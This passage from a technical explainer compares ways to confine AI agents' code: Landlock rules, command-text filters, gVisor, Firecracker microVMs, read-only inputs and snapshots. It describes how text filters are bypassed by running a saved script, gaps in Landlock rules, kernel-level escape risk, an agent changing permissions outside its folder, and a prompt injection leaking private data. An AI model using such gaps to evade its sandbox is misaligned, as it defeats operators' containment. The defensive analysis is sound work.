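The sandbox allows the read in both cases, so the different results come from `awk` and pandas. The chart also works, although Matplotlib keeps a font cache in the user's home folder by default and may print a warning when it can't write there. A developer can avoid the warning by setting Matplotlib's cache folder to one inside W.

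Two rules block the installation. The sandbox has no network connection, and even with one, `pip` would normally try to write to Python's library folder, which is outside W. The timeout may also hide the cause, because `pip` pauses between its attempts to connect and can use up most of the 10 seconds. If it runs out of time, the agent sees neither the warnings nor the final error, and may conclude that the package is just very large. A package proxy would need a route out of the namespace, so it is simpler for the developer to put the package file in W beforehand. `pip` can then install it into a subfolder of W without a network.

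The failed deletion is safe but hard to interpret. The error message, "Permission denied", does not list the writable folders or mention Landlock, whereas the smolagents interpreter lists the permitted modules when it blocks an import. The agent will probably suspect the file's ordinary permissions and try changing them with `chmod`. That command succeeds, because Landlock cannot yet restrict it, but the deletion still fails. The agent has then wasted a step and changed the permissions of a file outside W. A sentence in the prompt naming W as the only writable folder would probably prevent this.

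#### Why the language makes no difference

Both `rm` and Python's `os.remove` must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to delete a file. The kernel checks the file's location against the rules attached to the process, which Python has inherited from Bash. The same check applies to a compiled program, even if nobody can read its code.

The programs can still react differently to the same refusal. Landlock blocks direct moves from one folder to another unless a rule allows them, and Su and Wen's published list has no such rule. If the agent moves a chart between two subfolders of W with `mv`, the kernel refuses, so `mv` copies the file and deletes the original, and the agent notices nothing. Python's `os.rename` has no fallback and raises an `OSError` with the text "Invalid cross-device link", which is confusing because both folders are on the same disk.

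### Filters on the text of a command

Su and Wen also check the text of each command before the command runs. They reject commands that match a pattern for recursive deletion, which deletes a folder and everything in it, or for a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine stalls.

A filter like this is much weaker than a rule on the operation itself, because the same operation can be written in many ways. If the model writes a script called cleanup.py in one step and runs it in the next, the second command is only `python cleanup.py`, which doesn't show any deletion inside the script. Bash also fills in variables after the filter has read the text, so the command that runs may differ from the one the filter checked. The kernel checks the request later, when the program tries to act on a particular file, so rewording the command doesn't change what the kernel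 checks.

Text filters also block harmless work. An analyst might search a log for dangerous commands or remove a folder of temporary charts, and either command could match the pattern.

Wang and Zheng draw the same conclusion about checking the names and arguments of programs as they start, since hostile code can rename a tool or contain its own version. Their sandbox offers such checks only as a signal. For example, it can detect when a task moves from installing packages to running tests, then cut off the network for the rest of the run.

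The filter is still useful in Su and Wen's design because it checks for two acts that Landlock would allow, deleting everything in W and starting thousands of processes. Neither breaks a file rule. A text pattern will often be enough to stop an accident. A limit on the number of processes is more reliable against fork bombs, and Wang and Zheng's sandbox has one.

### Gaps in the file rules

Landlock provides slightly less protection than Su and Wen's two lines imply. According to Salaün, it cannot yet restrict several operations on a file's properties, including `chmod` and the call that looks up a file's size and date. Code in the sandbox may therefore learn the size of a file it cannot read.

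Other gaps depend on which rights the developer lists. Landlock has separate rights for writing to a file and emptying it, and Salaün strongly recommends controlling both together. Su and Wen's published list includes writing but not emptying, so if their code follows the list exactly, a program might still be able to empty a file outside W. The list also omits signals, which one program can use to stop another. A recent kernel can restrict both emptying and signals. Running the agent under a user account that owns nothing else would help with all of these gaps, including `chmod`.

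Older kernels support fewer of these rights. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever protection the kernel offers and run without the rest. That is sensible for a program that restricts itself in case it has a bug, but risky for model-written code, because the same agent could be confined on one machine and unconfined on another. Wang and Zheng's sandbox does not start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, which is the better choice here.

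Nobody seems to have tested Su and Wen's sandbox for security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on theirs, such as trying to read a forbidden folder or exceed a memory limit, and it behaved as intended in all ten. These results show that the rules work in ordinary use, but not whether they would withstand an attack.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Code confined by Landlock still calls the host's kernel directly, as it does in a plain container. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) describes this direct access as the main difference between containers and virtual machines. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them, and the same is true of processes confined by Landlock. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel bugs from the threats their sandbox addresses, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers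 on one machine.

gVisor adds a layer between a container and the host. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the code's system calls itself. If hostile code finds a way out of the container, according to Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, it reaches only this substitute kernel. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, add that administrator rights inside gVisor give no such rights on the host. An agent can therefore install system software in its sandbox without endangering the machine.

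Firecracker, presented for Amazon Web Services in *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), runs microVMs. The processor's virtualisation features separate each microVM from the host, but code inside it can still reach the host through a small program that imitates a few devices, such as a disk and a network card. Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, warned in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) that even a virtual machine may not contain a highly capable agent.

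| | Landlock sandbox | Plain container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the code's requests | The host's | The host's | gVisor's | Its own Linux kernel |
| Files | The host's, with most of them blocked | Its own image | Its own image | Its own disk |
| Main requirement | A recent Linux kernel | Container software | Container software and gVisor | Hardware virtualisation |
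| Approximate start-up time | 6 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, and the Landlock figure is for their sandbox, not Su and Wen's. They explain their measurement method only for their own sandbox and Docker, so the figures for gVisor and Firecracker are rougher.

#### Compatibility

Most command-line programs run normally under Landlock, except those that need to write in unexpected places. Sandboxed programs use the software installed on the machine, so an analysis may work on one computer and fail on another with a different version of pandas. A container image avoids this by including its own software.

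gVisor supports most Linux system calls but not every detail. Perot and Chen ran several agents, a Chrome browser and even Docker inside it. To run one web-crawling service, they had to replace host names with fixed addresses, because the tool that started its containers set up name lookup in a way that gVisor's network did not support. An agent that met this problem would see a name-lookup failure and might well blame the address.

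Landlock exists only on Linux. Mac users can run a Linux virtual machine instead, though this is less convenient. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what users could do in five macOS sandboxes for coding agents. Two passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12.

#### What isolation costs in practice

Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a line of text. Their sandbox added about 5 milliseconds, and the whole command took about 44 times as long in Docker. Redis, a database that works mainly in memory, ran as fast in their sandbox as without one, but at about 76 percent of that speed in Docker.

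*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20 to 40 percent to the time needed to read files sequentially. The paper calls this acceptable because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. This reasoning is less convincing for data analysis, where reading a large file can take most of the running time. A table that normally takes 10 seconds to read would take 12 to 14.

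Memory matters when many agents share a machine. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, each Docker container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 of them took up only 5 percent of a large server's memory. Firecracker itself adds at most about 5 MB for a small microVM, but the guest's kernel and programs also need memory.

For most analysis scripts, loading libraries takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) ran data-science code in gVisor and estimated that restoring a sandbox takes a fixed 0.32 seconds. Importing pandas, PyTorch or the language library NLTK from disk took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds. The difference between 6 and 300 milliseconds matters for an agent that runs dozens of short shell commands, but one that imports pandas in every script would gain more from a persistent interpreter.

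Su and Wen's file rules could make imports slower still. Python compiles a library's source code the first time it loads it and normally saves the result beside the library. That folder is outside W, so the save fails silently, and every script repeats the work unless an administrator has compiled the library in advance. In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, imports without compiled code took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, which could take up most of Su and Wen's 10-second limit before the analysis starts.

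Sivaraman and colleagues solve this by saving snapshots of sandboxes that have already loaded common libraries. Restoring one took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Some libraries change the behaviour of others when they load, so a snapshot containing one can affect a script that never imported it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving these libraries out.

### Protecting the data as well as the host

These boundaries all protect the host from the agent's code, but none protects the files that the agent is allowed to change. An agent that overwrites sales.csv destroys the original in a Firecracker microVM just as it does in W.

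#### Read-only originals

With Landlock, the developer can make the original sales.csv read-only by putting it in a separate folder, such as /data/input, and giving that folder the same rights as the system folders. An attempt to overwrite the file there fails with "Permission denied", but the agent can save its cleaned version in W under the same name or another.

The read-only folder must be beside W, not inside it. Within one set of Landlock rules, an action is allowed if a rule for the file or any folder above it allows it. The rule for W allows writing to everything below it, so a read-only rule for W/input would have no effect. The developer would see no error, and the agent could still overwrite the data. Trying to change a file in the folder would reveal the mistake.

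The agent can also work on a copy. Copying a file the size of sales.csv takes no noticeable time, but copying a table of several gigabytes takes time and disk space, so a copy-on-write system is more practical for large files. The agent can read the original files, and the system stores only its changes in a separate layer. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can do this and can preview which files would change. The developer can then apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. If the task was only to compute an average and the preview lists sales.csv, something has probably gone wrong.

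Salaün warns developers who combine Landlock with OverlayFS, the usual Linux system for such layers, that a rule for the original folder does not apply to the combined view, and vice versa. Landlock treats the two as unrelated, so the developer has to write the rule for the folder that the agent uses.

#### Snapshots

A snapshot is a saved state that the harness can restore. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that the effects of commands such as `rm`, `sed` and `pip install` stay on disk even if the harness deletes the step that ran them from the agent's history. Restoring a snapshot taken before that step can undo them.

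The harness has to restore the files and the programs' memory together. Suppose an agent with a persistent Python interpreter removes the pending sale from both the variable `sales` and the file sales.csv, and the harness then restores only the file. The file has four sales again, but the variable still has three. Code that counts the rows in the file and adds up the amounts in the variable would again get 125. In Su and Wen's shell, variables don't survive a command, so restoring the files is normally enough.

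Taking a snapshot can be slow. Dong and colleagues report that copying a folder takes 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on its size, and saving a Firecracker microVM's memory takes 0.2 to 2 seconds. Some file systems, such as Btrfs, can save the files alone in 10 to 100 milliseconds. DeltaBox saves both files and memory, but only what has changed since the last snapshot. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the model is generating its next action. Restoring takes about 2 milliseconds on average.

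Those times come from code-repair tasks, in which an average step changed about 12 percent of the memory and only 0.005 percent of the files. An analysis that rewrites a large table at every step would have more data to save. A harness does not have to take a snapshot at every step. *Planarian* (2026), another snapshot system, lets the user, the harness or the agent request one between any two tool calls, for example just before the agent changes its input files.

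Someone also has to notice the damage while the snapshot still exists. A missing row may go unnoticed until the next quarterly report, long after the harness has deleted its snapshots. Keeping the original read-only prevents the damage, so nobody has to catch it in time. Snapshots are more useful for work that has to change files, such as cleaning a large database in place. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, and Wang and Zheng likewise list network effects among the things their sandbox cannot undo.

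#### Private and misread data

Read-only access does not protect confidentiality, since code can copy whatever it can read. Wang and Zheng therefore split a task into stages with different rights. The first stage can read the private table but has no network access, and the second can use the network but cannot open the table. A pipe connects them, so the first stage can pass on a total without the customers' names. But the sandbox does not check what goes through the pipe, so a prompt injection that took over the first stage could send the names instead. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch that kind of leak, so the two methods could complement each other.

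File rules and snapshots do not correct a misreading such as `awk`'s 125. To catch it, the agent has to check the data, for example by counting non-numeric amounts before averaging.
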